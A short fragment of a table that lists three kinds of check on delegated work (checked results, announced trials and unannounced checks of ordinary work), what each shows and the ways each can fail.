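| Checked result | This result | The check covers only part of the subtask or misses side effects. |
| Announced trials | Competence | Somebody corrects the work, or the trial jobs are easier than the real ones. |
| Unannounced checks of ordinary work | Competence, and willingness on the current terms | The sample is too small, or the terms change later. |
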